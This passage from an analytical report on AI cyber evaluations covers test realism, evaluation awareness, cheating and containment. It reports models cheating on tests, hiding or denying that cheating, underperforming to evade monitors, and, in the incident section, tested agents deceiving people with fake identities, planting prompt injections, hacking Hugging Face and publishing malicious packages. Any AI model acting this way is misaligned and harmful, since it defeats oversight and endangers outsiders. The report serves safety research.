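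An artificial test can also support a sufficiently narrow conclusion. When Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. AISI added that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### A network with a defender

The most obvious omission from AISI's ranges is an active defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without an AI defender. On one network of 6 machines and another of 30, the attacker captured every flag when it was alone and none against the best of three defensive arrangements. In a military training scenario, it took all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a company scenario, it took 45% fewer machines with a defender present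 and advanced at a third of the speed.

Only part of these large effects comes from responding to an attack. The defender could also repair the network, and in one arrangement it had full control of every machine. Claude Opus 4.6 finished its first round of repairs on the smaller platform in 4 to 15 minutes of a 60-minute session. A company could have fixed the same vulnerabilities before any attack began, though its staff would have had to avoid breaking systems that other people were using. The one-hour session also gave the attacker little time to keep trying.

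The company scenario shows that detecting an attack isn't enough to stop it. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it never replaced the stolen credentials and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

Real attackers also have something to lose if they are caught. A criminal may lose a foothold that took weeks to obtain, and a spy may reveal methods that other victims can then look for. AISI's ranges before Zero Energy didn't penalise models for setting off alarms, so the models had no reason to work quietly. A model that had to avoid detection might complete the same attack more slowly, or it might fail, and a test without penalties doesn't show which.

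### The way in

Planted weaknesses used to be one of the strongest reasons to discount range results, but this objection is weaker now that two models have taken over Zero Energy without a planted route.

Planted weaknesses can also make a model look worse than it is. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Controlled to the Wild* that testers check an agent's findings against a list of known flaws, but nobody knows every flaw in a realistic target. A genuine flaw that isn't on the list counts as a false alarm. They recommend that experts periodically review the unmatched findings and add the genuine flaws to the list.

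Most ranges start the model inside the network, so they simulate an attack by a dishonest employee more realistically than one by an outsider who would have to break in. AISI deliberately assumed an attacker with an ordinary researcher's access in the exercise on its own platform.

Safeguards affect the result less predictably. In the university study, Claude Code refused the task, but the researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, met no refusals, even though one version ran partly on the same model. A test with safeguards on therefore measures how they work in one scaffold, and an attacker may use another. A test with safeguards off is realistic for an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed.

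### Old machines and real people

Simulated networks are small and new, whereas the university's network had about 8,000 machines, including some that nobody had updated for years. ARTEMIS exploited an old server from the command line. None of the ten professionals exploited it, because their browsers wouldn't load its outdated web page and they gave up. But ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten found, because reaching it required a graphical interface. It isn't clear whether an old, untidy network favours AI attackers overall.

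A cyber range has no employees, so the attacker can't trick anyone into opening an attachment, but nobody will report a strange login either. The data are also artificial. The model knows it has succeeded when it finds the flag, a piece of text planted as the target, while a real thief has to work out which of many files are worth stealing.

Ordinary user activity makes a defender's work harder, but few tests include it. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) is one that does. It covers 134 simulated attacks on networks with AI defenders, some with simulated users and some without. The defender that best limited the damage from attacks also caused the most harm through its own defensive actions. A test that ignores this harm favours defenders that shut systems down at the first suspicion.

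### Time and help

Professional penetration tests usually last one to two weeks, according to Lin and colleagues, and a serious attacker can take longer. Laboratory runs end when their budget runs out. Conde and colleagues therefore recommend combining several runs against a target and scoring them as one campaign, because an agent that varies its approach may find different flaws each time.

Human help also affects how well agents perform. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two simulated intrusions, one of nine steps and one of ten. Agents that followed an expert's plan completed more steps than agents that worked alone or wrote their own plans, but all of them failed often. The main causes were commands that didn't run properly, mistakes with credentials and an unstable test environment. The instability was partly a fault of the laboratory, so some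 of those failures may reveal little about the agents.

### When the agent is the target

The same conditions affect tests of attacks on an agent, but often in a different direction. A tester puts the malicious message directly into the email assistant's context, whereas in the owner's mailbox a spam filter might remove it first. The tester may also have switched off the filters around the product, and may leave out the step where the owner gives approval.

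Other simplifications make an agent look safer than it is. Chu criticises existing benchmarks for testing agents one at a time, which leaves out attacks that spread from one agent to another. Chu also points out that most evaluations leave out false alarms, although an owner who gets too many will switch the defence off.

The table compares the two kinds of test. "Overstates" means that the test makes the danger look greater than it would be in deployment.

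| Condition | AI as attacker | Agent as target |
|---|---|---|
| Active defenders and alerts | Overstates: nobody cuts the attack off. | Overstates: monitoring and the owner's approval are often missing. |
| Planted weaknesses | Overstates: a way through is certain to exist. | Overstates: the tester makes sure the agent reads the malicious text. |
| Starting access | Overstates for an attacker who must break in; about right for one with a stolen password. | Overstates for a stranger who never sees the agent's replies; about right for one practising on a copy. |
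| Safeguards | Switched off, overstates for the public product. Switched on, understates for attackers who can avoid them. | Overstates if the product's normal defences are off. |
| Size and age of the network | Unclear: a large, old network has more ways in but takes longer to search. | Understates: a new test agent has few tools, no old notes and no other agents around it. |
| Real users and data | Unclear: there are no staff to deceive and none to notice anything odd. | Understates: real owners approve messages by habit and switch off defences that annoy them. |
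| Length of operation | Understates: the budget can end a run that is still making progress. | Understates: the session ends before a delayed attack takes effect. |
| Cost of being caught | Overstates: noise costs the attacker nothing. | Overstates where every attempt must go through the live service. |
| Human help for the attacker | Understates: no expert steps in when the model gets stuck. | Understates with fixed attacks; about right in competitions with human attackers. |

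The rows can't be added up, because one condition may matter more than all the others together, but the conditions do affect which claims a test can support. Vishwarupe and colleagues show that a test result is a safe upper limit on real danger only if the test makes the harm more likely than deployment would. If some test conditions make the harm less likely, the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit. The test can still show that a model can do something under the tested conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model will do so in deployment. The deployment rate may exceed a given threshold even if the test result is comfortably below it.

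### Results from real systems

The university study comes closest to a direct comparison of laboratory and field results, because three of the systems also have scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. The live score combines the difficulty and seriousness of the flaws each system reported.

| System | Cybench tasks solved | Score on the live network | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
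| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 |

The first two systems use the same model and did almost equally well on Cybench. Lin and colleagues attribute the small difference to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent, though it had only six valid findings to CyAgent's four. The two CyAgent systems also ranked in the opposite order there, but with one run each, that could easily be chance.

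Persistence probably explains part of the difference. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS worked through the ten hours that counted. A capture-the-flag task has a definite end, so it is a poor test of whether an agent will stop too soon on a job without one. ARTEMIS's main difficulty was spotting flaws. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once.

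The study can't show how the agents would have done against defenders, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the warning about relying on capture-the-flag results probably still holds.

The British government has run a field trial with newer models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI to look for flaws in their public code. The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Some of the findings were critical, though the Centre doesn't say how many, and some were flaws that the organisations already knew about and had protected against in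 other ways. The organisations have fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The trial shows that models can find real flaws that nobody planted. Since the code was public, an attacker could have started with the same material. But finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and the trial had no defenders.

The Centre warns that a model with a high benchmark score may not be good at finding and fixing real flaws. It concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it. Teams got the best results when they divided the work into narrow stages and had experts check anything important. The agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, so careless teams could overload their colleagues.

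AISI's exercise on its own platform went further, because the models also attacked a running system. This was a separate copy of the platform with no real users or data, but the same defences as the original. One model found a chain of five steps by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. Finding it cost under £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

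A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI reported what the systems detected, but not whether a response team would have stopped the agent in time.

There is little field evidence about AI defenders either. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of AI systems that sort security alerts, found that only 9 of 87 core studies used real alert data or a working deployment, while another 65 relied on public benchmarks. *ARENA* (2026) criticises developers of AI agents that investigate and contain attacks for validating the agents in one environment and deploying them in another, on the unstated assumption that their skill will carry over.

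### The evaluation gap

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before a model's release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. They think these tests often overstate usefulness by leaving out the complexity of real tasks. They also warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

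The gap between test results and practical usefulness may be much smaller for attackers than for legitimate users. An accountant can't use a program that gets one report in three wrong, but a criminal who attacks a thousand companies can ignore the failures and profit from the rest. A test that overstates a model's usefulness to legitimate users therefore doesn't necessarily overstate its danger.

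The report uses evidence published before December 2025, so it predates AISI's two ranges with finished runs, Zero Energy and both British exercises. The newer work shows that models can find and exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, which narrows the gap between laboratory tests and real deployments in one respect. It shows much less about what happens when a competent human team responds.

### Do tests overstate or understate the danger?

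The argument that tests overstate the danger goes as follows:

1. In most tests, nobody responds to the attack.
2. At real organisations, somebody does.
3. A response stops many attacks that would otherwise succeed.
4. So models succeed less often against real organisations than in tests.

The first premise is true of AISI's ranges. The second is true of large companies with a security team, but many small organisations have nobody on duty at night, and an attacker can target them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* supports the third, but its defenders worked at machine speed, and human teams are much slower. According to *ARENA*, the median time to contain a breach is still measured in days, while the agent-run ransom attack described earlier took under ten hours.

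The opposite argument starts from the attacker's resources:

1. Testers give a model a particular scaffold, a limited budget and usually no human help.
2. Real attackers can have a better scaffold, skilled people and more time.
3. These advantages raise the success rate considerably.
4. So models succeed more often in real attacks than in tests.

Here too, the first premise is generally true. The second holds for the best attackers, but many attackers whose logs Cisco Talos read were less skilled than AISI's testers. For the third, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues in which attackers improved an agent's capability by more than 40% within a fixed computing budget. The university study and *Autonomous Adversary* also suggest that scaffolds and expert plans help. However, GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded in every run of Zero Energy, so better resources could make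 it faster or cheaper on that test but not more successful.

Both arguments can apply to the same test. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes one, AISI's test of open-weight models, which had neither special tuning nor defenders. A rough formula combines the two effects:

real success rate = test success rate × g × (1 − d)

Here g is the factor by which better resources raise the success rate, and d is the share of otherwise successful attacks that defenders stop. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of test runs and better resources double that to 60%. If defenders stop two thirds of those attacks, the real rate is 20%, and the test overstated the danger. If they stop one third, the real rate is 40%, and the test understated it. When g is 2, the test rate equals the real rate if defenders stop half of those attacks.

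Current evidence doesn't establish either number, so neither argument is stronger in general. The first is stronger for an organisation whose security team can act within an hour or two. For a small firm with no such team, d is close to zero, so the first argument does little to counter the second.

An experiment with four conditions could measure the effects of both defenders and extra resources. Testers would run a model on the same network with and without a response team, and with and without extra resources (a better scaffold, a larger budget and a human expert together). The network would have to be hard enough for the model to fail often without help, or the extra resources could do little to improve its results. Testers would need all four combinations because the effects may interact. For example, an expert might help most when there are defenders to avoid.

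Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 40% one by the usual statistical standards takes about 80 runs per condition, or 320 for four conditions. At $168 per run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, model use would cost about $54,000. The human defenders would cost far more. AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and would track how AI-run penetration tests perform on real systems.

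Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show how many organisations have defenders who respond in time. To find out, researchers would need to run authorised but unannounced exercises at many organisations and record how far the agent had got when somebody first intervened. Incident data could also help if companies reported failed attacks as well as successful ones.

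## Models that recognise a test or cheat on it

Comparing laboratory conditions with real ones is only useful if the model does the task it was set and behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, but models sometimes do neither.

### Recognising, holding back and cheating

Test recognition is a model's ability to tell that someone is evaluating it. A model may state this in its written reasoning (spoken recognition), or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal activity. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, means intentionally doing worse than the model could. Cheating means reaching the goal by a route that the rules forbid or the task's designers did not intend.

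A model may remark that a question looks like a test and then answer as it would have anyway. It can also cheat without recognising a test. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its checks might write code that just returns the expected answers, and it could do this as easily when working for a customer as when being tested. Sometimes a model does both. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark its questions came from, found the answer key and used it.

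Recognising a test can change a model's score only if the model acts on it. If it does, a safety test will probably make the model look better behaved than it is, while a capability score could move either way. Undetected cheating raises a capability score. A model that solves 30% of tasks honestly and gets away with cheating on another 7% scores 37%.

If a model may be underperforming deliberately, a failed test is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a model that failed still had a 29% chance of being able to take over the network. If a capable model also deliberately underperformed in a quarter of its runs, its pass rate would fall from 60% to 45%, and the chance that a failing model was capable would rise to about 36%.

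### Cheating in cyber tasks

The best evidence on cheating is AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. It covers capture-the-flag tasks, each with a defined scope and rules, in which nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI had a language model read the full record of each run's reasoning and actions and label anything out of scope or against the rules. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating they had already found by hand.

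Britain's safety institute tested five frontier models, and all of them tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 18%. If the other models had about as many runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating and thinks the details of a model's training matter more, but five models from two developers are too few to settle that.

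These rates are minimums, because the monitor may have missed some attempts to cheat. They also include failed attempts, of which there may be many. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge those results contain no undetected cheating.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the test software for answers. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. Such cheating is awkward to score in a hacking test, because a model that gets the flag by breaking into the wrong machine hasn't done the task but has shown that it can break into a machine. It makes sense to leave these runs out of the score and report them separately.

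When asked what they had done, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI doesn't use "cheating" to imply an intention to deceive. The models' written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Testers therefore have to check what the model did, which takes time. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

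### The comparison with malware

Malware analysts have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. Malware authors responded by writing programs that check for signs of a sandbox and behave harmlessly if they find any. Such a file passes inspection and attacks when it reaches a real victim.

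Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, draw the parallel with AI agents. Once a program can observe the conditions of its test, its behaviour can depend on them. They think this is plausible for an agent that works over many steps, can examine its surroundings through its tools, and was developed through a process that rewards looking safe. The agent doesn't need a hostile purpose for this to happen. If a developer repeatedly keeps the version that scores best on safety tests, some of the versions kept may be good at the tests in particular.

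The comparison applies to what a tester can conclude. A clean result shows how the subject behaves in settings like the test, and more runs in the same setting won't show how it behaves elsewhere. The comparison also applies to tools. A realistic test of an agent has to include them, but the agent can use them to learn more about where it is.

Some malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox and deliberately hides its harmful behaviour if it is. The malware's author wrote that check, knows what it hides and expects to profit from it, so an analyst who finds the check has good evidence of bad intent. A language model's ability to recognise a test is much weaker evidence of bad intent, because it can arise without anyone building it in. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that in one family of open models, the internal difference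 between test prompts and ordinary ones was present even before the developers trained the model to follow instructions. Unlike such malware, a model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

The closest match to malware is a model that somebody has deliberately given a backdoor. Aonzo and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived safety training. They call the evidence on AI agents preliminary and don't claim that agents are malware. Their comparison is a good reason to design tests as if the model might react to them, but it doesn't show how often models do.

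### How often models recognise a test

The first systematic measurements of whether models recognise a test date from 2025. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from real-world ones in one model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

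By autumn 2025, models were recognising tests often enough to affect what companies published. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which invented scenarios tempted the model to commit crimes such as blackmail. The model so often said it was in a test that Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

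More recent figures vary widely, largely because they measure different things. Those for Anthropic's models include the following.

| What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of one alignment test in which Claude Opus 4.7 spoke of being in a test | about 9% |
| Problems in a coding benchmark with internal signs of recognition | about 26% |
| Cases in a test of destructive coding with internal signs of recognition | 16% |
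| Real conversations with internal signs of recognition | under 1% |
| Audit transcripts in which internal signs linked recognition to a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Vishwarupe and colleagues collected the first four from Anthropic's reports. The contrast with real conversations matters most, because it suggests that the internal signs reflect something about tests and don't appear everywhere.

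*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the 43% from the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2. The equivalent figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that recognition was connected to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema complains that the card doesn't give the direction or size of the effect. Recognition might have made the model more honest in those transcripts, or only changed some detail of the answer.

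The measured rate of test recognition can depend more on the method of measurement than on the model. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports clearly stated recognition in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning but only 2.6% of the summaries, so a tester who sees only summaries would record about half as much.

The scoring scale can make an even larger difference. Heidari and colleagues had a judge model score 3,000 answers from each of six open-weight models on a strict scale from 0 to 3, and at most 6.1% of any model's answers scored above zero. When they rescored the answers from 0 to 100, between 57% and 67% of those from the fully trained versions of one model family scored above zero. They say that the choice of scale doesn't alter their conclusions, which may be true of their correlations, but it does alter the rate. The rise from 32% to 43% across Anthropic's recent models was apparently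 measured in one way, so it is more informative than any comparison between companies.

### Does recognition change what a model does?

For a safety claim, the important quantity is the difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call it the evaluation differential:

evaluation differential = rate in test-like settings − rate in deployment-like settings

They give an invented example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of real cases. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 5% + 20% = 25%, so the claim is false even though the 5% test result seemed to support it.

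They also prove that an average over both settings can't reveal the differential. One model might misbehave every time in one setting and never in the other, while a second misbehaves half the time in both. With equal numbers of runs in each setting, both average 50%. The proof is elementary, and reporting the two rates separately solves the problem. Building a convincing deployment-like setting is much harder, and may be impossible for some tasks that exist only as tests.

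Spoken recognition of a test may have no effect on what the model does next, and some evidence supports this objection. Heidari and colleagues compared the internal signal with what the models wrote, prompt by prompt, and found a correlation below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six, a randomly chosen internal direction matched the text at least as well. The researchers also review evidence that spoken recognition has little causal effect on benchmark behaviour in open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise concludes that detecting a test and behaving differently in one are only weakly linked, though it examines behaviour in depth in just one model.

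Researchers have also manipulated models' recognition of tests to see whether it affects their behaviour, which correlations alone can't establish. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that covert behaviour became more common when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they introduced such reasoning. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic damped the internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Damping a feature may have side effects, which weakens this evidence, but the result is consistent with OpenAI and Apollo's finding.

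*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on one of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task that offered a forbidden shortcut, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same statement made little difference (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so this may be an example of the effect missing from the system card. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The statement may also have worked as a hint to behave well, and being told about a test isn't the same as recognising one.

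Whether recognising a test makes a model more or less compliant seems to depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. A single rate of test recognition therefore combines remarks that predict opposite behaviour.

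A model can also behave differently in a test without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After the researchers removed every detected mention of a test from the reasoning, the difference between test and deployment was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in the other. The models were trained to behave this way, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not that it is common. The objection is right that stated recognition of a test is a poor measure of the effect on behaviour, but for the same reason, a model that doesn't mention the test may still be behaving differently because of it.

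There is less evidence on deliberate underperformance. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in 99.3% of cases where models had been led to underperform, they reasoned openly about doing so and gave the right answer once the researchers replaced that reasoning. The replacement reasoning came from runs that had ended in the right answer, so it may have helped simply by containing the solution. Another weakness of such experiments is that models may notice the change. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models can detect inserted or edited text in their earlier output more often than would be expected by chance.

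OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. This shows that the model can hold back when instructed, but gives no sign that it does so unprompted. If a future model did hold back unprompted, being able to read its reasoning would be poor protection.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Better training may well explain much of that improvement, but a model that recognised the test would get the same perfect score. OpenAI says that the absence of failures has to be read alongside its findings on test recognition.

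### Remedies

Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same task in several versions of the test setup and reporting the worst result. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs in four versions and 15% in a fifth, the average is 4.6%, which hides the much higher rate in the fifth.

The worst result can also be due to chance. If the true rate is 5% in each of ten settings, with 40 runs in each, the chance that at least one setting shows 12.5% or more is about 39%. Testers should therefore repeat the worst setting with fresh runs before drawing conclusions from it.

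A second recommendation is to let the agent work in conditions very close to the live system while holding back any irreversible action. With the owner's permission, the designer could test the email assistant on a copy of the owner's real mailbox and have the scaffold hold every outgoing message. Invented mail is easier to share with other testers, but the assistant may treat it differently. Comparing the assistant's behaviour on real and invented mail would give a rough estimate of the differential.

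To detect cheating, evaluators should review transcripts, using an automated monitor to flag suspicious runs and people to check them. Reviewers who are short of time should start with the successful runs, since cheating there can inflate a capability score. Reviewers looking for deliberate underperformance should start with the failures, especially on tasks easier than others the model has solved.

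Developers can also try to suppress a model's recognition of a test by intervening on its internals during the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* reports that this worked on a model trained to behave differently in tests. Outside testers need access to the model's internals to do this, which is one reason IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers standardise meaningful access for independent evaluators.

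Training a model to stop mentioning tests would be a mistake, because it could remove the visible warning without changing the behaviour, much as happened when Montoya and colleagues removed the words. It would be better to train the model to behave consistently. According to cheema, Anthropic's published principles say Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but may say when it thinks it is. If that training succeeded, a model's recognising a test would do little to distort its score.

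Checking whether it has succeeded requires evidence from real use, where recognition appears to be rarest. Aonzo and colleagues suggest repeating adversarial tests at unpredictable times after release. The developer could then compare the results with those of routine monitoring, provided that it applies the same definition of misbehaviour to both. Detecting rare misbehaviour takes a lot of data, though. If a model misbehaves in one real task out of 10,000, a reviewer would have to examine about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

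## Keeping realistic tests from harming outsiders

The features that make a test of an agent realistic can also let the agent affect people outside it. A human intruder can look things up and download tools, so testers who want to know what a model could do for an intruder may give it internet access. They also switch off the filters that would block an attack. An agent set up this way has much of what it needs to attack outsiders. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked outsiders.

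### Breaches and misused access

Containment is the set of barriers that limit what a tested agent can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. A breach occurs when the agent gets past one of these barriers. An agent can also do harm without a breach, by using access that the testers gave it for another purpose.

Suppose the designer of the email assistant tests it on a copy of the owner's mailbox. If the test software holds all outgoing mail and the assistant finds a way to send a message anyway, the assistant has breached containment, and a stronger barrier would help. If the designer leaves sending switched on to make the test realistic, a message can reach the real supplier without any breach, so the designer needs to give the assistant less access.

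### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In AISI's case, the testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. It disabled the developers' filters against hacking and used virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems.

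On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

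The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would take such actions again, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

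In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to other people. It planted instructions where it expected AI coding tools to read them, which is indirect prompt injection with the tested model as the attacker.

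The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited real-world effects. It acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. AISI's explanation is that the agents kept looking for ways to complete a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within its scope. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act against outsiders online. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as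 models improved.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI breach involved agents that the company had meant to cut off from the internet and from each other. They could install software only through an internal package service, and they escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets. OpenAI reports that they also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

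Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed much of this from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

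The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which they had to attack a program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives that group's share of the tasks discussed on the message board as 93%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

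(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing the task. They kept going because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

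The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began joined the attack. A few agents refused. The agents also rejected a proposal to email the real owner of a dataset. In AISI's test, by contrast, the agent wrote to real people under false names.

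OpenAI had several chances to intervene before it discovered the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Staff traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way.

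METR's investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which left out the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days on site and could not run the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigation provides good evidence of what the agents did and wrote during one week. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the evidence on those comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

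### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during hacking tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

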